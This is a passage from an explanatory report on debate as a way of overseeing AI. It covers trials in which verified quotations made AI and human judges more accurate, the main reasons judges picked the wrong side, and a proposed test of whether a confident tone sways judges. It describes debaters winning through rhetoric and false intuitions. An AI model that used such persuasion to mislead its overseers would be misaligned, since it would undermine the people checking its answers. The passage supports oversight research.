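Evidence that the judge can trust makes it harder for either side to win by persuasion. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the sides could use only verified quotations, only their own arguments, or both. An AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The debaters' own words mainly helped the side with the wrong answer. The human workers in Jain and colleagues' study also did best with quotations and no commentary, although their task was different.

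An opposing debater helps only if it notices the other side's error and the judge notices its reply, and it can't remove a preference that the judge brings to the debate. In the 2023 story trial, judges made about 24 mistakes in debates. The side with the right answer had failed to present important evidence in 46% of these, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. Less often, the wrong side had appealed to a false intuition (29%) or rhetoric and style had won the judge over (8%, or two debates).

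None of the human trials varied how confident one side sounded while keeping its evidence the same. Researchers could test this cheaply with existing transcripts by rewriting only the correct side's arguments in a tentative tone, then only the incorrect side's, and comparing the judges' accuracy. Running the test with and without verified quotations would show whether this evidence makes judges less sensitive to tone.
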